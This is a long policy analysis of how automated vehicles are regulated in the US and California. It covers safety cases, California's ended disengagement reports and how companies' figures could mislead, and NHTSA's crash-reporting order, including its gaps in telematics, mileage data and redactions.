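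NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency had wanted to oversee a large share of automated driving through the program and concluded that few companies would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, had warned that for most applicants the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, wanted the program to be mandatory. The carmakers were probably right, since a company whose vehicles already meet the federal standards can deploy them without NHTSA's approval and so had little to gain by volunteering. This lack of incentive is a good reason to expect a voluntary program to fail, but it isn't an argument against a compulsory one.

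Two bills in Congress would make safety cases compulsory. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers of any ADS to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators. Manufacturers could certify their own safety cases, according to a Sidley lawyer's analysis cited in Smart Cities Dive's account of the draft bill. A company would have to put its reasoning in writing, and NHTSA could examine it if something went wrong, but no official would have to find it convincing before the vehicle went into service. A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February, but it has since stalled. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, opposed the bill's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority" in testimony (Brooks 2026).

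The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, applies the idea to commercial trucks and buses. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that an automated vehicle performs at least as safely as one driven by a human. The House transport committee approved the bill 62 to 2 on May 22, according to a law firm's briefing, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite the briefing's title, this was not a vote of the whole House.

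The bill was still not law in mid-November, after the Democrats had won the House. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee next, has said he will not start from scratch. The safety-case requirement therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving. But safety campaigners criticize the bill for speeding the arrival of untested automated vehicles.

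The Trump administration favors tests of driving ability. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, told Bloomberg in an interview republished by Claims Journal that he wants tests objective enough for a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. He hopes to finish them before the president's term ends in January 2029. A safety case can't offer that certainty, because someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough. But manufacturers that know the test scenarios in advance can tune their software to pass. The International Transport Forum therefore recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and choose some at random. Regulators could reasonably use both, with tests for common situations and a safety case for those that no test covers.

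### What happened after the permits

Companies with California permits still had serious problems. The DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023 and barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars malfunctioned during a power outage in San Francisco and contributed to traffic jams there on July 4. Both companies had passed through California's testing stages, so the stages didn't reveal everything that could go wrong.

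This record is weaker evidence about the 2026 rules, because Cruise and Waymo got their original permits before California required a safety case. The older permits may also have kept worse systems off the road. A rejected or discouraged applicant leaves no crash record, so the failures of permitted fleets are easier to see than any harm the permits prevented.

A permit seems more valuable for what it lets the regulator do afterwards. The DMV can now limit how many vehicles a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, without first proving a defect in the vehicle's design. By contrast, NHTSA took 29 months to close its query into Zoox's certificate, while the vehicles stayed on the road.

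Emergency scenes show the same difference. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Morrison wrote to developers about automated vehicles that had failed to yield to first responders or blocked their work, and invited the developers to meetings. California's new rules already require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. A company that disobeys could lose its permit.

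The most obvious drawback of approval is delay. California barred driverless heavy trucks until the new rules took effect. In 2023 the governor vetoed a bill to keep them off the roads, and the DMV then spent more than two years writing rules to allow them (Mishra, 2026). In the meantime Aurora, a Silicon Valley company, ran its trucks in Texas. The UN's technical regulation took about ten years to draft, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In Britain, an earlier law passed in 2018 let ministers list vehicles as automated, but by June 2026 they had listed none (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

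Whether these delays did harm depends on how safe the vehicles would have been. California's wait probably led to more deaths if automated trucks crash less than human drivers do, and fewer if they crash more. Approval is also not always slower. Germany approved Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system for highway traffic, in December 2021, and California did not give it a permit until June 2023. The German authority could apply an existing UN regulation for such systems, which suggests that more of the delay comes from writing the rules than from applying them.

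A more basic problem is that the regulator depends on the company's data. The company designs the tests, runs the simulations and selects the results that go into the safety case. An outside assessor can check the reasoning, but may not be able to check the software. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues surveyed the research in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2024) and concluded that existing methods could not meet the challenges of AI systems. They note, for example, that retraining a neural network changes its behavior and makes earlier validation obsolete. A regulator that approves a system before deployment therefore faces the same difficulty with later software updates as one that relies on self-certification, unless it requires the company to revise the safety case and reads the revision.

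There is almost no evidence on whether approval before deployment leads to better outcomes. California's safety-case rule is seven months old, the UN regulation is not yet in force, and Britain has not finished its system. Comparing countries' road deaths would not help, because nearly all involve human drivers. It might be better to compare Waymo's record in California with its record in states that demand less before deployment, but the cities differ in traffic and weather. And if Waymo improves its software to satisfy California and then installs it everywhere, other states benefit too, so the comparison would show no difference even if California's rules worked.

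## What did disengagement reports measure, and why did California drop them?

Disengagement reports recorded how often a test vehicle stopped driving itself, usually because the test driver took over. The count therefore depended on how cautious the drivers were and where they drove, as well as on how good the software was. California collected the reports from 2014 until its 2026 rules ended the requirement. In 2020 they were still the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public, according to Claims Journal (2020), and people used them to rank companies.

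### What companies had to report

The old rule, section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations (*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*), applied to every company with a permit to test automated vehicles on the state's public roads. It defined a disengagement as a switch out of automated mode because the technology had failed or because the vehicle could not continue safely unless the test driver took control immediately. For test vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat, companies had to report any deactivation needed for safety.

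Companies filed the reports once a year. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, whether a driver was present, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. They also described the cause in language a non-technical person could follow. They listed how many miles each vehicle had driven in automated mode each month but did not have to split those miles by type of road, so readers could not calculate separate disengagement rates for freeways and city streets from the reports.

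The rule covered only testing. Commercial driverless service runs under a deployment permit, and California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) confirms that companies did not have to report disengagements during that service. Level 2 cars were also exempt because the state's permit rules apply only to Levels 3 to 5, so a company could test a Level 2 system on the same streets, with similar human supervision, without reporting disengagements. In the last full reporting year, which ended in November 2025, all permit holders logged a total of just over 9 million test miles. Waymo's passenger service alone drove more than three times as far in California in the third quarter of 2026.

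### How miles per disengagement became a ranking

Serious crashes are too rare to reveal much about a test fleet's safety. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calculated that a vehicle would have to drive 30 million miles to show that it matched human drivers' rate of fatal accidents. Disengagements happen far more often, and the paper explains that counting them appealed to people because each one seemed to be "almost an accident".

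Dividing miles by disengagements gives a single number per company, and the press used it to rank them. Fortune (2017) declared Waymo the leader after the company's rate fell from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles in a year. Waymo (2019) publicized its next improvements. The table combines figures from both with later ones from The Robot Report, a trade news site.

| Year | Company | Miles per disengagement |
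|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Waymo | about 5,100 |
| 2018 | Waymo | 11,017 |
| 2020 | Cruise | 28,520 |
| 2023 | Zoox | 177,602 |
| 2023 | WeRide | 21,191 |
| 2023 | Waymo | 17,311 |

The 2023 figures are a poor comparison of the companies' software. Zoox's figure was ten times as good as Waymo's, but Waymo had the largest and most varied service area of the three, and its commercial driverless miles did not count. Cruise reported no disengagements for 2023, the year in which the DMV suspended its permits. Companies quoted the numbers when they were flattering, but by early 2021 both Waymo and Cruise had called the reports misleading. The Robot Report noted this in the same article that quotes Cruise announcing its 28,520 miles.

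### Why the safer developer can rank lower

Suppose two developers each drive 100,000 test miles (an invented figure). One tests in a dense city and tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. The other tests on wide suburban roads and tells its drivers to take over only when they are sure they need to.

| | City developer | Suburban developer |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult situations met | 5,000 | 1,000 |
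| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 5 | 4 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 45 | 6 |
| Total disengagements | 50 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The suburban developer scores five times higher, even though its software would have crashed in one of every 250 difficult situations, compared with one of every 1,000 for the city developer's.

Most of the gap comes from the drivers' instructions. If the ranking counted only takeovers that prevented a crash, the city developer would average 20,000 miles per takeover and the suburban one 25,000. The suburban developer would still lead because its streets are easier. On those streets, the city developer's drivers would have to prevent about one crash per 100,000 miles instead of five, if the difficult situations there were just as hard.

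Companies also disagreed about what to count. The rule covered takeovers that safe operation "requires", and a company often decides afterwards whether a takeover was required by simulating what the vehicle would have done without the driver. If the vehicle would have driven safely, some companies might report the disengagement and others might not, according to The Robot Report. Brad Ideas' *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* called the result a "messy statistic". The California DMV recorded that a commenter had asked for more specific and consistent reporting during an earlier revision of the rules.

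The choice of routes distorts the ranking even if all companies count disengagements the same way. A company learns most by testing its cars where they struggle, but this worsens its disengagement rate. Companies also tested for different purposes. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, only Waymo and Cruise had large, general-purpose test programs in the 2016 data.

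The ranking also rewarded companies for letting their test drivers wait longer before taking over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the disengagement rate as a safety indicator creates an incentive to improve the rate instead of safety. The easiest way to improve it is for drivers to give the software another second to correct itself, but a car at 30 mph covers 13 meters in that second. Nobody could tell from the reports whether any company encouraged this. Even without encouragement, drivers who come to trust a vehicle will intervene less, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, so the rate falls even though the software hasn't changed.

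The most serious omission was that the reports didn't record what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Waymo tried to supply this for its own fleet in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles. It counted the vehicles' actual collisions and added those that its simulations predicted would have happened if the test driver had not taken over. California never required this kind of analysis, which is much closer to what a regulator wants to know, though the regulator has to trust the company's simulator.

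### What researchers got out of the data

Researchers found that the reports described test drivers' decisions more often than the software's. One study reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) used data up to 2020 and found that test drivers had started 80 percent of disengagements, because a maneuver made them uncomfortable or they did not trust the vehicle enough. Another, using data up to 2019, found that disengagements started by the system became rarer as companies gained experience, while drivers kept intervening at a high rate.

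A third study counted one accident for every 178 disengagements up to January 2017. That suggests most disengagements did not come close to an accident, but doesn't prove it, because drivers take over to prevent accidents.

Trends within one company are more informative than comparisons between companies, because a company's definitions and test areas may stay roughly the same from year to year. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used two years of records, from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo and Cruise had each driven more than a million miles by then, with about one disengagement per 10,000 miles. Over that many miles, a large change in the rate is probably not due to chance, although it may reflect a change in the drivers.

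Disengagement rates are less reliable for small fleets. Cruise's rate fell from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016, but its cars drove less than 5 miles in the first of those months, so the starting figure may be based on two or three disengagements.

The written descriptions might have been the most useful part of the reports, but many were repetitive or incomplete. Ward found that the 2023 data contained 6,584 disengagements from 21 companies but only 312 different descriptions, because each company tended to reuse its own stock wording. Researchers who tried to turn the reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios found that many lacked the detail to reconstruct what had happened. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021), which used language-processing software on the reports from 2014 to 2020,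 called the descriptions thorough, specific and ideal for the purpose, but Ward's results make this hard to accept.

Ward grouped the 312 descriptions by topic with machine learning and then labeled the groups by hand. The largest group covered 3,566 disengagements in which the vehicle departed from expected safe behavior. In 1,926 of these, the software planned a poor path because it had made a wrong prediction. Prediction may well have been the industry's main weakness that year, but when companies reuse their wording, a category may also be large because one company repeated the same phrase. The DMV had set no standard list of causes, so each research team invented its own, as *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes.

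### The DMV changes its mind

The DMV used the reports to discuss with manufacturers what was going wrong and how they were fixing it. Those discussions did not require one company's figures to be comparable with another's. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports as an example of data that can be valuable for monitoring without providing a valid ranking. Its argument is a good reason to stop ranking companies by disengagements, but not to stop collecting the data.

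In April 2025, California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed collecting more data through monthly reports with standard categories. Companies would have had to include every takeover that a test driver thought appropriate, even if a simulation later showed it was unnecessary. The only exceptions were disengagements the company expected, such as those in a planned test. These rules would have settled most of the arguments over definitions.

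Companies objected that they would have to report large numbers of routine events. By December the California DMV had agreed to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. In a document published with the 2026 rules, the DMV ultimately concluded that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also noted there that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports and had argued that other measures were more closely related to safety.

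The industry had an obvious interest in this outcome, but independent researchers had made similar criticisms for years. The DMV's account of its old rule is less convincing. The agency says section 227.50 required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the text covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. The DMV's description fits the broader version it proposed in April 2025 and then abandoned.

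San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the DMV to keep disengagement rates among its measures. Its *Feedback on Proposed Regulations for the Testing and Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also proposed that companies divide their mileage by place, road type and time of day, and that test and commercial fleets report the same data. Together with the DMV's April draft, these changes would have dealt with the differing definitions and much of the problem with routes. But they would have strengthened the incentive to delay takeovers, since every precautionary takeover would have counted against the company.

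### Can companies game the new reports?

Four kinds of report now do most of the work that disengagement reports once did.

| Report | What companies must report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A human takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle cannot continue and needs manual intervention | Driverless testing and deployment |
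| Hard braking | The vehicle loses at least 3 meters per second of speed, braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Testing |
| Miles traveled | Distance driven in automated mode | Testing and deployment |

Companies had 120 days to prepare after the rules took effect, so even the earliest data are only a few months old. The design is better in some respects, because companies report system failures monthly, with map coordinates and a standard category for each cause, and the commercial fleets are no longer exempt.

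System failures are the closest replacement for disengagements and leave companies similar room for judgment. The company decides whether its test driver was responding to a malfunction. A sensor that stops working clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a bad prediction by the software counts when every component works. Bad predictions were the largest cause Ward identified, and a company could classify such a takeover as precautionary and leave it out.

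Immobilizations are harder to hide, since a stopped car blocks the street in plain view, but they are difficult to define. San Francisco's Municipal Transportation Agency warned in its *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025) that the draft definition could exclude a vehicle waiting for help from a remote worker. With no time limit, the vehicle might stand there for 30 minutes without the company considering it immobilized. The draft also counted only vehicles in an "active travel lane", a term the agency said California law does not use.

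Hard braking leaves the least room for interpretation because the vehicle's own instruments measure it. But a company could program its cars to brake just below the threshold, which would be dangerous whenever hard braking is the right response. The DMV based the threshold partly on studies of human drivers, who often brake hard because they noticed a hazard late. Software may brake hard for other reasons, and SFMTA observed that a hard stop can be a sign of excellent or reckless driving. SFMTA also complained that the 35 mph minimum leaves out nearly all streets in San Francisco, where most of the state's automated driving has taken place.

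Mileage is easy to check against a vehicle's records, and a company has little to gain by misreporting it. But the company can still choose to drive where driving is easy. SFMTA asked for separate totals for each county and large city, but the DMV left this out of its December draft, so statewide totals can still combine miles on difficult streets with miles on easy ones.

### What the precautionary takeovers could show

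Under the new rules, a test driver can take over early without making the company's figures worse, which is probably the best argument for the change. But the DMV no longer routinely learns about situations in which a driver saw trouble coming and the system reported no fault.

Suppose an attentive driver had braked in time to prevent the Tempe crash, while Uber's software was still reclassifying Elaine Herzberg. Under California's old rule, the company would have had to report the takeover, because safe operation required it. Under the new one, it could argue that nothing had malfunctioned because the software had worked as designed. The hard-braking report would probably not cover the event either, since it applies only while the vehicle is in automated mode. The DMV can ask a company for details of a particular incident, but there would have been no crash to alert it to this one.

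## What do mandatory crash reports contain, and what do they miss?

Companies must report serious crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA within five days of learning about them. The reports give the agency enough detail to decide whether to investigate. But a company can report only the crashes it hears about, and it doesn't have to report how far its vehicles drove or any dangerous driving that didn't end in a crash.

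This duty comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. By law, the agency may "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". The 21 requests it sent Tesla about the Cybercab were a special order, whereas the Standing General Order applies to a long list of companies and stays in force for years.

### Who must report, and when

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, lists the companies that must report crashes. In May 2026 the list had 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators, and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. A company that is not on the list doesn't have to report until NHTSA adds it. Car owners and dealers never have to report.

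A crash counts if it happened on a public road and caused, or allegedly caused, damage or injury. The automated vehicle does not have to hit anything. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and the car behind swerves into a cyclist, the robotaxi counts as involved if someone alleges that its braking contributed to the crash.

The ADS or Level 2 system must also have been in use at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. If a Level 2 system switches off on a sharp bend and the car leaves the road four seconds later, the company still has to report the crash, even though the system was off at impact. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handover between system and driver, and for drivers who are unsure whether they or the system are in control. A driver's attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if it fails.

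The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice", which means information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified it. Its duties then depend on the type of system and the outcome of the crash, as these invented cases show.

| What happened with the system in use | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits a cyclist, who is bruised but declines to go to the hospital | Report in 5 days | Report in 5 days |
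| The car hits a barrier and needs a tow, with no airbag deployed and nobody hurt | Report in 5 days | No report |
| The car scrapes a parked car, causing $600 of damage | Report next month | No report |
| Another driver bumps the car while it is standing still, causing $600 of damage | No report | No report |
| The car runs a red light and hits nothing | No report | No report |

Deaths, trips to the hospital and airbag deployments also require a report within five days for both types of system, regardless of which vehicle the injured person was in or whose airbag went off. Monthly reports, due on the 15th of the following month, cover less serious crashes of ADS vehicles only.

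Companies fill in an online form with the vehicle's make, model and identification number, the type of road, what the vehicle was doing just before the crash and what it hit. They also state the worst injury alleged, whether the police investigated, and whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for. They then write a free-text narrative of what happened before, during and after the crash. A company that files late, incompletely or falsely risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day.

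### How the order has changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive change, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The second set a five-day deadline for reporting less serious crashes and revised the definition of a system in use (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The third made the largest cuts to the reporting requirements.

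| | 2021 order | 2023 amendment | 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | June 2021 | May 15, 2023 | June 16, 2025 |
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user involved | 1 day, with an update by day 10 | 1 day, with an update by day 10 | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment or tow-away only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days, but tow-aways count only for an ADS |
| Other ADS crashes | All, monthly | All, monthly | Monthly, except when another vehicle hits the ADS vehicle and causes $1,000 of damage or less |
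| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| A month without crashes | Company files a report saying so | Company files a report saying so | No report |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains the 2025 changes. The one-day limit forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also called the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Duplicate reports added little, and investigators sometimes mistook them for separate crashes.

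The extra four days to report probably matter little, given how NHTSA was using the reports. Dropping tow-away crashes for Level 2 systems seems a greater loss, because a car that steers itself into a barrier hard enough to need towing may have a defect, even if its driver is unhurt. The changes also make trends harder to interpret, since a fall in reports after June 2025 could come entirely from the new thresholds.

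### Is the order still in force?

The order is due to run until April 24, 2028. The 2023 version would have expired in April 2026, but the 2025 amendment started a new three-year term. NHTSA also wants to make the order a permanent regulation. While the order still had the earlier expiry date, the agency announced that it would propose such a regulation, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, but in May 2026 it still described the rule as planned.

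A separate approval is less secure. Federal agencies need permission from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, to collect information of this kind, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks it. The office last gave permission on March 6, 2023, for three years. On March 4, 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for an "extension". On May 26, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA asked for a "reinstatement" instead, which suggests that the permission had lapsed in between. If so, a company could have argued that it did not have to report during the gap. Companies apparently kept reporting, since the public data include reports up to May 15.

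NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, four of them from one person. Most supported it but asked for changes. Commenters wanted NHTSA to collect mileage, near misses and details such as traffic-signal timing, or to have outsiders verify the reports. One wanted to exempt Level 2 systems altogether. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for five business days instead of five calendar days. Carmakers had been pressing for clearer instructions since the order began. The alliance had earlier said that the first amendment settled only some of its concerns (Auto Innovators, 2021).

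NHTSA kept the order unchanged. It argued that outside verification would delay the reports, which are useful because they arrive while the evidence is fresh. It also estimated that each report takes a company two hours and that the whole system costs the industry about $2.4 million a year. That is roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies, which seems cheap for what the agency describes as a primary source of information about possible defects.

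### What the totals mean

NHTSA's estimates for the renewal give an idea of how many reports it receives each year.

| Estimated per year | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting | 43 | 67 |
| Initial five-day reports | 3,704 | 2,810 |
| Monthly crash reports | None required | 2,615 |
| Total crashes reported | 3,704 | 5,425 |

These figures are forecasts, although NHTSA says the Level 2 figure is consistent with what it has received under the 2025 rules. They don't show that an ADS is more dangerous than a Level 2 system, because nearly half of the ADS reports concern minor crashes that a Level 2 manufacturer would not have to report. Robotaxis also spend much of the day driving themselves through busy cities, while the owner of a Level 2 car may use the system only on the highway.

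Dividing the crashes by the miles driven with each system in use would remove some of the confusion, but the order does not require companies to report mileage. NHTSA's reason is that the order is meant to give early warning, not to compare companies. The agency can request mileage once it opens an investigation.

That is a fair description of the order's purpose, but mileage would also help with early warning, since a rise in a company's reports may come from a bigger fleet or from worse software. Reporting mileage would be little extra work for robotaxi operators, because those in California already give it to the state. It would be harder for some carmakers, whose cars may not record how far they travel with a Level 2 system on.

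### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

A robotaxi company usually learns of a crash at once because it monitors its own fleet. Most Level 2 cars, though, belong to private owners. Some send data to the manufacturer after a crash, using a technology called telematics. For the others, the manufacturer relies on owners, police or lawyers to report the crash. NHTSA warns on its data page that a manufacturer with better telematics may therefore report more crashes than others.

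Suppose Maker A's customers drive a total of 50 million miles in a year with a Level 2 system on, and so do Maker B's. Both groups have the same number of reportable crashes, but only Maker A's cars have telematics.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Share the manufacturer learns about | 90% | 30% |
| Reports to NHTSA | 90 | 30 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.8 | 0.6 |

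The two systems are equally safe, but Maker A's looks three times as dangerous. Dividing by mileage doesn't correct this, because the missing crashes distort the rate as much as the count. Maker B could have 250 crashes and still look safer, with 75 reports to Maker A's 90. If Maker B then installed telematics as good as Maker A's, its reports would triple even though its cars drove no differently.

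Dividing each company's reports by the share of crashes it learns about would correct the figures, since 90 ÷ 0.9 and 30 ÷ 0.3 both equal 100. Nobody knows those shares, but NHTSA could estimate them from an independent source. If police records showed 20 crashes with Maker B's system on, and Maker B had reported six of them, its share would be about 30 percent. The agency already checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. However, the police often can't tell whether a driver-assistance system was on. Manufacturers are also more likely to learn about crashes that the police record, so the estimate would probably be too high.

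A manufacturer can be unaware of even a fatal crash for weeks. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford had programs that collected data from its cars to evaluate how the system performed, but the NTSB found that Ford had not designed them to transmit crash data.

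Telematics can also fail in the worst crashes, because the impact may break the antenna or cut the power before the car has sent anything. When NHTSA closed its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla receives crash data only if the car has a cellular connection and an undamaged antenna. Even then, Tesla mostly heard about crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18 percent of the crashes that police record involve an airbag. Hitting a pedestrian often doesn't trigger one. If the driver dies and the car sends no data, there may be nobody to tell the manufacturer that the system was on.

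The order gives companies little reason to improve this, because a manufacturer that collects more data has to report more crashes, while one that receives no new information has no duty to look for it. Consumer Reports proposed that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its cars should have to identify and report crashes. NHTSA replied to comments on its definition of "notice" that the term already covers information from any source. That doesn't answer the objection, which is about information that never reaches the company.

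The proposal would have closed the gap at Ford, whose cars were already sending data. But a manufacturer could avoid the new duty by selling cars that can't transmit data. To prevent that, NHTSA would have to require telematics in every car with a Level 2 system, which would take a new vehicle standard, not just a change to the reporting order.

### Details withheld from the public

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the system was operating within its design conditions, and the narrative. In the narrative, a company brackets the words it considers confidential, and NHTSA keeps them out of the public file until its chief counsel rules on the request. A company can therefore keep those words secret for some time even if its claim is weak.

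The narrative is often the only field that could explain a crash. If a Level 2 car struck a cyclist, a reader could learn from the other fields that the car was traveling straight on a city street and that the cyclist went to the hospital. The reader would not learn whether the software failed to detect the cyclist or the driver overrode it by pressing the accelerator. Without the software version, readers also can't tell whether similar crashes became more common after an update.

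In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, three fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, was reportedly in use. They questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

Companies may have good reasons to protect some details, such as how their software classifies objects. NHTSA tells them to keep their confidentiality requests narrow. A company could usually redact a technical phrase without withholding the whole account of a crash. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential.

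NHTSA receives the full text, so it can still find a defect, but redaction stops others from checking whether the agency has missed one. Federal law bars NHTSA from sharing the withheld text even with state governments. Yet *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* points out that state agencies deal with these vehicles every day in crash investigations, enforcement and emergency response. A state deciding whether to restrict a company's permit may have to ask the company for an account that NHTSA already has.

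### Dangerous driving without a crash

The order covers only collisions, so it misses many of the problems that have recently worried regulators. The Waymo cars that entered construction zones near Burlingame hit nothing, so the order didn't require a report. Driving past a stopped school bus is illegal because a child might be crossing, but if no child is there, the company has nothing to report. A robotaxi can also block an ambulance for several minutes without touching it. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that NHTSA's administrator called interference with emergency vehicles a "clear pattern" in July.

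NHTSA declined to add near misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. Near misses would also be hard to define. A regulator would have to decide how close two vehicles must come, and companies could disagree about that much as they disagreed about disengagements in California. The clearer traffic violations are better candidates. For example, it is clear whether a car passed a school bus that had its red lights flashing, and robotaxis have cameras that record it.

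For now, NHTSA depends on complaints, news stories and local officials to learn about these incidents. That works fairly well when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine in San Francisco, where plenty of people will notice, but less well on an empty road late at night, where only the vehicle's own records may show what happened.

The 2025 amendment left out some collisions that might have been informative. When another driver bumps into an ADS vehicle and causes less than $1,000 of damage, the company usually doesn't have to report it. Most such bumps are the other driver's fault, but a series of them might show that the software brakes when drivers behind don't expect it to. NHTSA acknowledges that automated vehicles can contribute to crashes even when stationary, but it judged from thousands of earlier reports that minor collisions were less likely to help its investigators.

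### How the reports help investigators

NHTSA knew much less about these crashes before 2021. Its older early-warning rules require manufacturers to report deaths and some injuries, but only four times a year and only when someone claims that a defect was involved. Those reports don't identify which vehicles had an ADS or Level 2 system, and companies that only operate automated vehicles don't have to file them. By the time a crash appeared in a report, it was often too late for investigators to examine the vehicle or the scene.

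The order is better suited to finding a hazard than to measuring it, because a few similar crashes can justify an investigation even if no one knows the crash rate. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in about 2.4 million vehicles after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which had killed a pedestrian. Engineers could learn almost nothing about overall risk from four crashes among so many vehicles, but the crashes gave them a specific question to examine, which was whether the system can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras.

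NHTSA can also find such patterns from other sources. In September 2026 it began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 others (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Comma.ai must report serious crashes, so NHTSA can expect to hear of any more that the company learns about during the investigation.

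In its May notice, NHTSA wrote that Level 2 reports had informed "numerous" investigations, but it didn't name them or say how many it would have opened anyway. The reports' contribution can be hard to separate from that of other evidence, as in the investigation of FSD that began in October 2025. NHTSA had six reports of crashes in which a Tesla ran a red light and collided with another vehicle, and 18 complaints about how the system behaved at traffic lights. The crash reports showed that the problem could injure people, while the complaints gave investigators examples that the order would not have required Tesla to report.

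## Can the reports show whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers?

The reports can show this for Waymo, at least for injuries. The company publishes how far its cars drive, so researchers can divide the crashes it reports to NHTSA by its mileage. Waymo's own studies and an independent one all find that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo has not yet shown the same for deaths, which are much rarer. Tesla and the other robotaxi companies don't publish comparable mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether their cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

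### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs the number of crashes, the miles driven, and a benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers in similar conditions. Most of the difficulty is in establishing the benchmark.

Researchers comparing automated vehicles with human drivers have to count the same thing for both. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, according to Waymo's safety data page. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts every robotaxi in a crash, including one that another driver hits, so the matching human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look over 70 percent worse.

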